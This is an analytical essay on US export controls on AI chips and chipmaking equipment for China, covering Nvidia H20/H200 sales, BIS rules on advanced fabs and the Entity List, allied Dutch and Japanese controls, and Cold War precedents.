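After leaving office, Sullivan explained to Schneider in *Jake Sullivan*, an interview for the podcast ChinaTalk, why the United States had sought the largest possible lead but stopped well short of a total cut-off. He said officials worried that China would retaliate, wanted a threshold that separated national security from ordinary consumer goods, and had to win the support of allies, companies and a divided government.

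He admitted that they had not got all the levels right. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, had met the 2022 limits by slowing the links between chips, and officials had to rewrite the limits a year later. Chinese buyers had stockpiled machines before the controls took effect.

Sullivan was less sure about equipment. Schneider argued that the biggest decision had been whether to use the foreign direct product rule, which could have forced Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to comply from the start, and that equipment sales to China had doubled and doubled again. Sullivan agreed that China had obtained more equipment because his team negotiated with allies instead of coercing them. He thought coercion would have done real long-term harm, but said he couldn't prove it and wasn't sure what the right answer was.

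Sullivan was more confident that a small yard had limited Chinese retaliation. An acquaintance in the technology industry had told him that the yard should be big and include mature chips. Sullivan thought events in 2025 had shown that the small yard was the right choice. He said China had tolerated his controls but retaliated strongly after President Trump imposed 145% tariffs, by restricting rare earths (metals used in strong magnets, including those in missiles).

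Triolo instead blames American technology controls for the rare earth restrictions, and the dates partly support both accounts. China began requiring licences for seven rare earths on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which fits Sullivan's account. It announced much wider restrictions on 9 October, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates, which fits Triolo's. Triolo also says that Beijing had been preparing its licensing system since 2022. If so, the long delay may be due more to the time China needed to build that system than to the small size of the yard.

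### Selling AI chips again

The second Trump administration has moved back towards a relative lead in one area, finished AI chips. Nvidia had weakened its H20 chip to meet the American limits of October 2023, but it was still very good at inference, or running an AI model after training. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, with a presumption of denial. Trump reversed that decision within months, and in December he agreed to sales of the H200, a more powerful chip that Nvidia had not weakened for China.

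In January 2026 BIS began to review applications to export H200 chips to China case by case, subject to security conditions. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Under the arrangement, they had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them, before going to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

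David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, questioned the logic of an absolute lead, arguing that denying chips to China gives Chinese companies a huge incentive to replace American hardware and software and then compete with it abroad. He and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted to sell China less advanced chips so that its developers would stay "addicted" to American technology. Huang pointed out that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China. In the formula's terms, they claimed that r is lower with sales than without them.

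Opponents from both parties replied that even these chips would help Chinese companies train and run better models, and that each exception would make the next one easier. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, opposed selling even the H20. Matt Pottinger and David Feith, who had both worked for Trump, signed a letter to the Commerce secretary in July 2025 arguing that the H20 was not outdated, because inference had become so important, and that China's military would benefit from it.

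They have a point about what "outdated" means. Huang and Sacks persuaded Trump partly by arguing that the H200 was a full generation, or more than 18 months, behind Nvidia's best. But a chip that far behind can still be well ahead of anything made in China, given how weak McGuire found China's best chips to be. The old practice was meant to keep China behind, but judging chips only against the best American ones could help China advance faster.

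Quantity matters too. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026. That stockpile of a chip Washington regarded as safe to sell was 0.75 to 3 times Huawei's estimated output of AI chips in 2025.

Those chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland. China had already taken offence at the talk of addiction, and Triolo thinks it probably told companies not to buy the H20. It let in the H200 slowly and selectively. Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first ones arrived in August. Each buyer's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Several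 large internet companies received about 10,000 each.

This counts against the argument from dependence, which works only if China agrees to become dependent. A government that holds back chips its own companies want is trying to replace American technology whether or not Washington sells it. A defender of sales could answer, roughly as Triolo does, that China became this determined only after the 2022 controls. Even if that's true, it's an argument about the 2022 decision, and selling now doesn't return China to its earlier attitude.

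Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. It then stopped selling them, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why or for how long.

### A new sliding scale?

Triolo wants Washington to turn these exceptions into a system. He sets out three options: sell China no advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment, keep the existing thresholds, or adopt a clear sliding scale based on performance. He favours the third, which officials would update regularly with advice from a standing panel of industry experts. Enforcement would concentrate on the few products at the frontier.

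Triolo suggests, for example, putting the line for Nvidia's chips at Rubin, due late in 2026, or Feynman, due in 2028. China could then buy anything older, including Blackwell and the generation before it, Hopper, which includes the H200. He makes the same argument about fabs, finding it odd to sell China the H200, which TSMC makes on a 5 nm process, while treating 16/14 nm production as too advanced. He would redraw the line for equipment at 3 or 2 nm and lift all controls on memory chips and the tools to make them.

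His case is strongest on clarity. He notes that officials changed the limits on AI chips repeatedly after October 2022, and that Nvidia twice redesigned a product to meet limits that officials then changed. A published scale would spare companies these repeated changes. His argument about where to set the scale is much less convincing. He says the 2022 thresholds are out of date because Chinese firms already operate beyond them, but a fab that can make some 7 nm chips may still be unable to make many, and new machines would remove that limit.

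Washington's H200 policy is not really a sliding scale, because nobody has promised that Blackwell will become available once Rubin is on sale, and Congress is trying to prevent that. In July, lawmakers were moving to put three export control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Senate Banking chairman, Tim Scott, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while the H200 would remain available case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bill had not passed by early December.

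The executive branch's actions also conflicted. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The same month, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. Its press release says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also extends licence requirements to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

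### Equipment

Washington has not applied its reasoning about the H200 to the machines that make chips. In July 2025, the same month Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended new controls on the subsystems inside chipmaking machines, because existing rules covered the main systems but left many of their components uncontrolled. It also recommended using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against allies that backfill. The November 2026 rule also tightened controls, by making it harder for fabs to show that the logic chips they make for unapproved designers fall outside them.

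Selling chips while withholding machines can be a consistent policy. A company that buys an H200 gets one chip, which will be obsolete in a few years, and the seller can stop supplying more at any time, as Nvidia did. A fab that buys an immersion scanner can use it to make chips for many years. And if the aim of selling chips is to keep Chinese developers using Nvidia, equipping the fabs that produce Huawei's alternative would undermine it.

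But the argument for keeping China dependent on American technology applies to chipmaking machines at least as well as to chips. American toolmakers could argue, as Nvidia did, that sales pay for research and keep customers away from Chinese rivals. Chinese toolmakers had only a small share of their home market, so there was still a lot of dependence to preserve. The Action Plan did not explain why the administration accepts this reasoning for finished processors but not for etching machines.

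The clearest exception for equipment depends on who owns the fab. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix run fabs in China, and in January 2026 American officials renewed a special arrangement for supplying them. Triolo expects that as these fabs expand, Washington will have to approve tools well beyond the limits it sets for Chinese-owned memory fabs.

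## How do the US rules combine limits on fabs, companies and the whole country?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built most of the American controls on chipmaking equipment in three stages, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It said its 2022 rules took a "scalpel approach", with the narrowest restrictions that would hold back China's military. Many companies that commented on them were surprised by how broad they were. Both sides had a point, because one 2022 control covered a short list of specialised tools and another extended even to screws and tubing.

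### What counts as an advanced fab

Several of the controls apply only to fabs that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set thresholds for logic chips and two kinds of memory: NAND, which keeps data when the power is off, and DRAM, a computer's working memory. A fab counts as advanced if its chips meet any of these thresholds.

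| Chip | October 2022 | October 2023 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14 nm or below, or any non-planar transistor | Same | Same |
| NAND | 128 layers or more | Same | Same |
| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Same, with a set method of calculation | Memory cell under 0.0026 square micrometres, density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through the chip |

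Non-planar transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. Node names are loosely defined, so a company could call a 14 nm process something else, but it can't hide the shape of its transistors. One commenter also pointed out that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, so in 2023 BIS tied the term to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap.

The logic and NAND thresholds have stayed the same since October 2022, although the leading chipmakers have moved from 3 nm to 2 nm. The latest BIS rule, from November 2026, deals mainly with AI chips, and none of the changes Morrison Foerster lists alters the equipment controls.

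In December 2024 BIS changed the DRAM threshold from half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) to limits on cell area and density. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains the change as a way to cover stacked memory and other denser designs. The first limit on cell area, 0.0019 square micrometres, was equivalent to the old half-pitch threshold of 18 nm, because a standard DRAM cell covers six times the square of the half-pitch (6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres). Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) raised the limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, equivalent to a half-pitch of about 21 nm, which brought slightly older memory under control.

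The rules apply these thresholds to a "facility", which in practice means a building. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) gives the example of a campus with 14 nm production in one building and 28 nm production in another. Only the first building counts as an advanced fab, but if both lines shared a building, the whole building would count. Sites that only assemble, test or package chips don't count, as long as their work doesn't change the chip's technology level.

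This definition keeps the yard small, measured by the number of places it covers. But it gives a Chinese company a good reason to put its advanced line in a separate building, and requires the seller to know which building on the campus a machine will end up in.

### Supplies and servicing for advanced fabs

Sellers need a licence to send an advanced fab any item under US jurisdiction. BIS estimated that this control and a related one on Chinese toolmakers would add only 25 licence applications a year. The toolmaker that filed 196 applications to supply SMIC was averaging 49 a year on its own. The low estimate makes sense if BIS expected most sellers to give up such business instead of applying.

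Several companies asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish a list of advanced fabs. They complained that two exporters could investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions, giving the less careful one an advantage. BIS replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that it generally shared the preference for naming buyers and would add more of them to the Entity List. But the list would never be exhaustive, so sellers would still have to check customers themselves. BIS also accepted that some sellers might abandon legal business or apply for licences they didn't need, but expected this to fade as it published more guidance.

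Another commenter warned that Chinese foundries may resell part or all of a production line to a company that makes military products, and doubted that Washington could control a machine once it was in China. BIS answered that such transfers already required its permission, that toolmakers usually have staff on site, and that some licences require a Chinese import certificate. The on-site staff are the most useful of these safeguards because an engineer who regularly visits a 28 nm fab would probably notice a missing scanner, but the toolmaker would then have to report a good customer.

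BIS restricted people as well as goods. Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to ship equipment to an advanced fab, arrange its shipment or service it there, even if the equipment is outside US jurisdiction. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Clerical work is exempt. For the tools on the countrywide list, the restriction applies anywhere in China, whatever the fab makes.

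The law lets BIS restrict what Americans do, not just what they export, only for certain purposes, such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. BIS therefore argued that advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A commenter objected that no ally had placed a similar restriction on its own citizens. In 2023 BIS eased the restriction for Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries.

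### Tools restricted throughout China

The countrywide list of 2022 was short, and BIS expected it to generate about 50 extra license applications a year. Many of its entries described ways of depositing metals such as cobalt, which fabs use for very fine wiring. BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications for sales to Chinese-owned buyers.

A countrywide control treats all buyers alike, so only the description of the tool can keep it narrow. Companies soon found that some descriptions were too broad. BIS rewrote an entry that covered tungsten deposition, which chipmakers had used at 90 nm and above for more than two decades, and dropped another that covered machines widely used at 65 nm. In many other entries, BIS replaced "capable of" with "designed for", which exempts tools that can do advanced work but were built for something else.

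While narrowing these descriptions, BIS added more types of tools and extended the controls to Macau and other places under US arms embargoes. In December 2024 it added eight categories to the control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These categories cover equipment, related software and technology, and high-bandwidth memory, a stacked form of DRAM that AI chips need.

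Careful wording works for a tool that only advanced fabs need, but not for a node-agnostic machine such as an immersion scanner.

### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

In one of the broadest controls of 2022, BIS required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would help someone in China develop or produce chipmaking equipment. The control did not depend on which chips a fab made, so it covered equipment for old chips as well as new ones. One company in the business of crystal pullers, which help make the silicon for wafers, told BIS that its engineers had been advised to stop work and that it could not survive without a licence.

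BIS agreed that this was too broad. In 2023 it limited the control to goods on the Commerce Control List, which excluded the screws and tubing. It also limited the control to parts for equipment that forms circuits on the wafer, and gave companies from the United States and friendly countries a temporary general licence to keep using Chinese suppliers. Spare parts for finished machines fall outside this control, although other rules may still cover them.

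BIS refused to exempt parts for older types of equipment. It argued that if China could make its own tools, including node-agnostic ones, the limits on advanced fabs would lose their effect. BIS thus acknowledged that denying foreign machines to a few fabs achieves little if a Chinese company can supply the same machines, so it backed up its fab-level control with a countrywide one.

After the 2023 change, an American firm could again sell a Chinese toolmaker any component that was not on the control list. This gap is probably part of the reason the White House recommended new controls on subsystems in 2025.

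### Named companies and their affiliates

On 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS also placed an extra restriction covering foreign-made goods on nine of them and on seven entities already on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) provided the legal basis for reaching those goods. According to a BIS summary, this restriction also applies to any company located at a facility that makes advanced logic or DRAM, whether or not BIS has named the company. The provision is therefore both a company-level and a fab-level control. It doesn't mention facilities that make advanced NAND, so it applies to companies at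 those facilities only if BIS has named them.

The affiliates rule, which would stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, is suspended until 10 January 2027. BIS first suspended it for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension by two months.

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two governments. On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would continue to suspend its own restrictions on exports to 16 American entities, also for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The affiliates rule was meant to stop evasion, but it has become part of a trade bargain. While the rule is suspended, a parent company's listing does not cover its unlisted subsidiaries, but the rules on advanced fabs still apply to any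 advanced fab a subsidiary runs.

### Letters about two Hua Hong fabs

BIS can also target a single factory without writing a new rule, by sending "is-informed" letters that tell individual suppliers they now need a licence for a particular customer or site. In urgent cases it can tell them orally, but it must follow up in writing within two working days.

In spring 2026 it used such letters to halt some shipments to two fabs belonging to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were believed to be among the recipients, according to *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Commerce had approved Hua Hong NEC as one of its "trusted" customers in 2007.

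The two fabs show why sellers wanted a list. According to Reuters's sources, Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, had been developing 7 nm chips at Fab 6 in Shanghai since 2025, with help from SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei. Huali's website described Fab 6 as a 28/22 nm site, so a seller who relied on public information could easily have taken it for a mature fab. The website did not mention Fab 8a, which sources believed was still under construction.

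Letters are fast, but they bind only the companies that receive them. McGuire called these letters overdue but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. BIS turned similar letters from 2022 into industry-wide rules, but it has not always done so under Trump.

### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Some advanced fabs in China belong to companies from South Korea and Taiwan, which are US partners. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. In October 2022 BIS adopted a presumption of denial for licences to supply Chinese-owned fabs, but promised to review applications for these foreign-owned fabs case by case. It also issued authorisations, reportedly for a year, so that some multinational companies could keep operating. In 2023 it moved to a presumption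 of approval for the foreign-owned fabs and gave the Korean ones open-ended permission under the Validated End-User programme. TSMC later received a similar permission.

In 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department revoked these permissions, which it called a "Biden-era loophole", and replaced them with annual licences that limit the quantity of equipment, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Suppliers can keep the fabs running, but the department said in August 2025 that it did not intend to license upgrades.

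SK Hynix is testing that policy. It wants to install American tools in empty space at its Dalian plant, and its American subsidiary Solidigm plans to invest about $45 billion in two NAND plants in New York. The company says it needs the revenue from Dalian to help pay for the New York plants, a version of the argument Laskai and Sacks made in 2018. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, still did not want to allow more tools that would upgrade or expand production in China, though the department had not formally refused. The two sides were negotiating separately over the 2027 licence to keep the plant running.

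Kessler's position is stricter than a presumption of approval suggests. A South Korean owner still gets better treatment than a Chinese one, but ownership alone no longer decides how a fab is treated. If Kessler objects to more advanced capacity in China regardless of who owns it, the policy for these fabs has moved closer to a countrywide control.

### Dutch and Japanese controls

The Netherlands and Japan rely mainly on lists of items, and neither list names China. The Dutch require a licence to send listed machines anywhere outside the European Union. Japan has required licences for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Its procedures are simpler for exports to 42 countries and territories, which do not include China.

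| Scope or activity | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide | Licence for listed tools, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers | No EUV machines for China; licence for advanced immersion scanners and some deposition and measuring tools | Licence for listed tools, including lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning equipment |
| Fab-level | Licence for any item going to a building that makes advanced chips | No equivalent general rule; officials can consider the fab when they review a licence | No equivalent general rule; officials can consider the fab when they review a licence |
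| Company-level | Entity List, plus letters to suppliers | No equivalent list of Chinese chipmakers | A list of buyers of concern over weapons of mass destruction, not a list aimed at chipmakers |
| Servicing | Limits on US persons, eased for those working for American and allied companies | No equivalent limit on Dutch citizens; listed parts, software and technology need a licence | No equivalent limit on Japanese citizens; listed parts, software and technology need a licence |
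| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Licence for listed items that will help to make chipmaking equipment | No equivalent general rule | No equivalent general rule |

The US exempts Japan and the Netherlands from its foreign direct product rule, so exports from those countries face narrower restrictions than exports by American companies. A tool on neither its home country's control list nor the American one can often go from Japan or the Netherlands to an advanced Chinese fab, while an American company needs a licence to send the same fab even a box of screws.

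### The order for a scanner

The Chinese company in the earlier example, which has one 28 nm fab and one 7 nm fab, orders an NXT:1980i for the 28 nm fab. ASML will ship it from the Netherlands.

In 2023 BIS wrote a control-list entry for scanners of this class and set a "0% de minimis" rule for it. A foreign-made machine sent to China usually comes under US jurisdiction only if American content exceeds 25% of its value. At 0%, any American content is enough. But the rule applied only to scanners intended for making advanced chips, and only if the exporting country did not have its own export controls on the scanner. The Dutch government introduced such controls in September 2024, when it added the NXT:1970i and 1980i to its licensing list.

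So ASML now has to apply to the Dutch government for a licence whichever Chinese company is buying, even an unrelated maker of car chips. The requirement works like a countrywide control, but the Dutch review each application on its merits, so the decision can still depend on the fab. They would probably approve a sale to the 28 nm fab if they believed the company's account of it, and refuse one to the 7 nm fab. Because of the Dutch exemption, the buyer being on the American Entity List would not normally be enough to block the scanner, though Dutch officials could take the listing into account. ASML could not sell an NXT:2000i or an EUV machine to either fab.

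The company also needs American tools to go with its scanner. These need no licence if the seller has established that the fab makes only mature chips, the tools are not on the countrywide list, and BIS has neither listed the buyer nor written to the seller about the site. One fab may therefore get three different licensing results for three machines on the same production line.

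## Can the yard stay small when the aim is the largest possible lead?

A small yard is compatible in principle with the largest possible lead. The yard is the set of technologies to control, and the lead is how far ahead to stay in them. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead only in foundational technologies. To widen that lead without enlarging the yard, a government can raise the fence by refusing more licences, catching more smugglers and bringing in more allies.

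The Biden administration had some grounds for saying it had kept the yard small. McGuire, who wanted stricter rules, told Congress that the administration could have banned sales to China of any chipmaking equipment containing American technology, which would in effect have stopped such sales from anywhere in the world. Instead, it restricted a list of tools and sales to a set of fabs. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that the 2022 rules on AI chips covered only the most advanced ones and let American companies keep selling weaker ones. BIS (2024) also pointed out that an export control is a licence requirement rather than a ban, though the difference is small where BIS presumes denial.

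Aiming for a lead "as large as possible" gives officials no reason to leave anything out of the controls. If selling a tool would help China advance a little, blocking the sale makes the lead a little larger. Keeping the yard small therefore requires a separate limit, which holds only if officials accept a smaller lead than they could have had.

### How controls spread

A fixed threshold covers more ordinary goods as chip technology advances. BIS's threshold for logic chips, 16/14 nm, was four nodes behind the frontier in October 2022 (14, 10, 7, 5, 3). BIS has not changed it since, and it is now five nodes behind.

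Triolo isn't quite right to blame this on the framework never clearly defining "advanced", since BIS defines an advanced DRAM cell to a fraction of a square micrometre. But BIS has no test for when a chip has stopped being advanced. A defender of the controls could answer that the danger doesn't depend on the frontier, because if a 14 nm chip improves a Chinese missile, it does so however far TSMC has progressed. On that view, the yard still holds the same goods as in 2022, though they are now less novel. That answer is reasonable, but it requires officials to work out which weapons need which chips, as GAO asked them to do in 2002.

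Withholding a product also leads to withholding the means of making it. McGuire argues that the United States can keep AI chips from China only as long as China can't make them itself. BIS followed this reasoning in its October 2022 rules, restricting the chips, the machines for fabs that could make them, and the parts Chinese toolmakers could use to build replacement machines. BIS narrowed the controls on parts a year later, so officials can stop this expansion, but in 2025 the White House recommended resuming it.

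Closing workarounds also expands the controls. After BIS restricted shipments of AI chips to China, Chinese companies could still get them through subsidiaries abroad, so in October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries. Chinese companies could also rent computing power from foreign data centres, so BIS restricted that too in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which is fair, but BIS could describe the next control the same way. It did try to leave ordinary commerce alone by exempting the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

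A foundational technology also depends on other technologies. Until December 2024 American controls concentrated on logic chips, and Chinese firms could still buy high-bandwidth memory in what the analyst Gregory Allen called "massive volumes". AI systems need that memory, so BIS added it to the yard. Triolo thinks the yard can grow this way almost without limit. He writes that the government pulled in whole supply chains, including those for wind turbines and batteries, by calling computing, biotechnology and green technology vital to national security. He exaggerates, because calling a technology vital doesn't restrict its export, and the controls he goes on to criticise are mostly on chips and chipmaking equipment.

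His better example is YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND memory. BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, citing the risk that it would divert memory to Huawei, which was already on the list. Triolo says the memory was for consumer devices such as smartphones. If he is right, BIS restricted YMTC mainly because it might supply another listed company.

A government that wanted only a two-generation lead would also have to restrict tools and close loopholes. But it would release older items as the frontier moved, as in Gates's cascade, and the releases might roughly balance the additions. When the aim is the largest possible lead, officials have no regular occasion to release anything, which is part of why the yard grows.

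In CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), Geoffrey Gertz, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, argued that the administration's wider goals conflicted. It wanted to transform the geopolitics of technology without upending the global economic order, and he thought it was falling short on both. He expected Trump to use Biden's controls at full force. Trump threatened to, but he also traded some of them away.

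### How the Cold War list grew

CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War committee, also set out to control a few military technologies and let other trade continue. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) explains why its list of controlled technologies grew anyway.

One reason was that officials couldn't separate the Soviet economy from the Soviet military. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the US Defense Department, urged the government to control know-how rather than products. It even supported controls on ordinary commercial computers, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The department then drew up a list of fifteen broad areas of technology, from software to underwater systems.

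Presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet behaviour, such as the trial of a dissident or the invasion of Afghanistan. No official wanted Congress to blame them for a sale that later looked bad. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. In Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno explains that this was tempting because the allies had denied the Soviets supercomputers, and the Soviets might get close to the same power by linking personal computers.

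Lind and Mastanduno see the same pressures today. A former Biden official told them that keeping the yard small was a daily battle, as the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies pushed to expand it. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US government added six Chinese aerospace firms to the Entity List. Mastanduno expects that a Chinese move against Taiwan would bring pressure to deny China almost everything.

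None of these pressures depends on wanting the largest possible lead, so going back to a relative lead might not keep the yard small either.

Lind and Mastanduno also argue that a longer list weakens enforcement, but their evidence for this is more mixed. They say CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its embargo was narrow, and that by the 1970s exceptions numbered in the thousands each year. But the most damaging sales they describe were of things that belonged on even a short list. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets milling machines that made their submarines' propellers quieter. Détente and profit explain those sales at least as well as the length of the list does.

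A French sale of similar milling machines fits their argument better. It persuaded Toshiba to go ahead, and the French government excused it partly by saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. Governments find it easier to ignore a limit they consider arbitrary.

A long list also takes up officials' time, which was Gates's complaint in 2010. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports a March 2026 survey in which 56% of chip and information technology companies said their licence reviews took more than 180 days on average. Such delays could come from an overloaded system or from an administration slowing decisions during trade talks with China, as it may have done in 2025.

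Even so, Mastanduno thinks that export controls are worth the effort if governments keep the list short and don't expect too much from it.

### Counting items, buyers and trade

The yard contains more items than it did in 2002, when it held about 20 kinds of chipmaking equipment and materials. Lind and Mastanduno count several dozen additions in October 2023 and another 24 types of equipment in December 2024. Covington counts only eight new categories in the December rule, presumably because one category can cover several tools.

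BIS has also removed a few items. In November 2026 it deleted the entry for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS had never enforced the rule that created the entry, so the deletion changed little in practice. The number of listed items is also a poor measure of how far the controls reach at advanced fabs, where they already cover everything under US jurisdiction.

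The number of Chinese buyers on the Entity List grew faster, at least until 2025. CSIS gives yearly figures, and the think tank CNAS publishes its own count, based on official government notices, in *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2024, 2025 and 2026 editions). The latest figure comes from Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026).

| Period | Chinese additions to the Entity List | Counted by |
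|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | About 10 a year | CSIS |
| First Trump administration (2017–2021) | 259 in total | CNAS |
| 2019–2022 | About 50 a year | CSIS |
| 2023 | 154 | CSIS |
| 2024 | 264 or 263 | CSIS and CNAS |
| 2025, under Trump | 95 | CNAS |
| October 2025 to 26 June 2026 | 0 | Koren and Spicher |

CSIS and CNAS have nearly the same count for 2024 but differ on earlier years. CSIS's averages imply about 250 additions from 2014 to 2022, fewer than CNAS found in Trump's first term alone. CNAS counts every listed subsidiary separately and includes Hong Kong, which may explain the difference. By CNAS's count, the pace roughly quadrupled, from about 65 a year in Trump's first term to 263 in 2024, which is still a big increase but much smaller than the jump from 10 to 264 in CSIS's figures.

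Only about half of the 2024 additions concerned chips. BIS listed 132 of the 263 for contributing to China's advanced chip industry, 59 for supporting Russia's war in Ukraine and 55 for other work on military modernisation, including the balloon programme. Most of the chip listings probably came in the package of 2 December.

A longer list doesn't always restrict more buyers, either. Koren and Spicher point out that the networks that buy restricted goods keep moving to new intermediaries and that companies change their names. BIS had listed one firm, Tenco, for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, and the firm changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024. BIS has to keep updating the list just to restrict the same people, which raises the fence without enlarging the yard.

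The affiliates rule, which BIS suspended as part of the trade truce with China, would have greatly enlarged the yard without adding any technologies to it. WireScreen, a company that tracks Chinese business ownership, estimated that the number of Chinese parties under Entity List restrictions could rise from about 1,300 to more than 20,000.

The pause in new listings also seems to come from the truce rather than from a decision that the yard was too big. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026), an interagency committee had already approved many more companies for the list, including the AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, but the government had not published their names. BIS also still added some controls without changing the list. In spring 2026, its letters about the two Hua Hong fabs restricted new sites.

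Share of trade would be the best measure of how much ordinary business the controls affect, but it is also the hardest to get. The closest evidence is licence applications. BIS received five applications involving listed Chinese companies in 2018 and 1,751 in 2021, when they made up about 28% of all its applications for China, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS attributed much of the rise to its listings of Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Listing two very large buyers may therefore affect trade more than listing hundreds of small ones.

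The 2021 peak came before Sullivan's speech, so the aim of a maximal lead can't have caused it. The peak also doesn't show how much trade the controls stopped, since BIS approved many applications and some sellers never applied because they expected a refusal. By this measure, the yard clearly grew between 2018 and 2021, but it is uncertain whether it has grown since. A lot of trade in chipmaking equipment stayed outside the controls, as Sullivan accepted.

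### Too broad or too narrow?

Douglas Fuller recalls that when BIS announced the October 2022 rules, many people complained that the rules were written too broadly and might cover equipment for less advanced chips. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) argues that the original idea was sound but that Biden kept adding chips and controls. It argues for reviving the small yard, but acknowledges that deciding how small to make it is the biggest challenge.

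Other critics think the controls left out too much. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* calls the October 2022 rules excellent but gives those of December 2024 no better than a C+, because they came late and made too many concessions. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* says the 2022 equipment controls left a critical gap, and recommends limits based on what a machine can do. McGuire's example is SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line. American companies can't supply it at all, but it has continued to benefit from tools and maintenance from allied countries.

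Both groups can be right because they are looking at different parts of the yard. American rules restrict even ordinary supplies for advanced fabs, while for years ASML could sell Chinese companies scanners capable of making 7 nm chips. Making the yard smaller would not have prevented those sales, and adding hundreds of companies to the Entity List did not prevent them either.

McGuire would fix it by restricting all equipment capable of advanced production throughout China. That might add only a few types of machine to the list, but it would affect many companies that make ordinary chips, since fabs use the same scanners for ordinary and advanced chips. His second reason for the restriction is to keep China from dominating the market for mature chips. Lind and Mastanduno note that Congress has debated cutting China off from all American chip technology because of the same fear. Sullivan's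 case for a maximal lead was about advanced chips. If Washington takes on the mature market as well, it will be putting ordinary chips in the yard deliberately, rather than as a side effect of restricting advanced ones.

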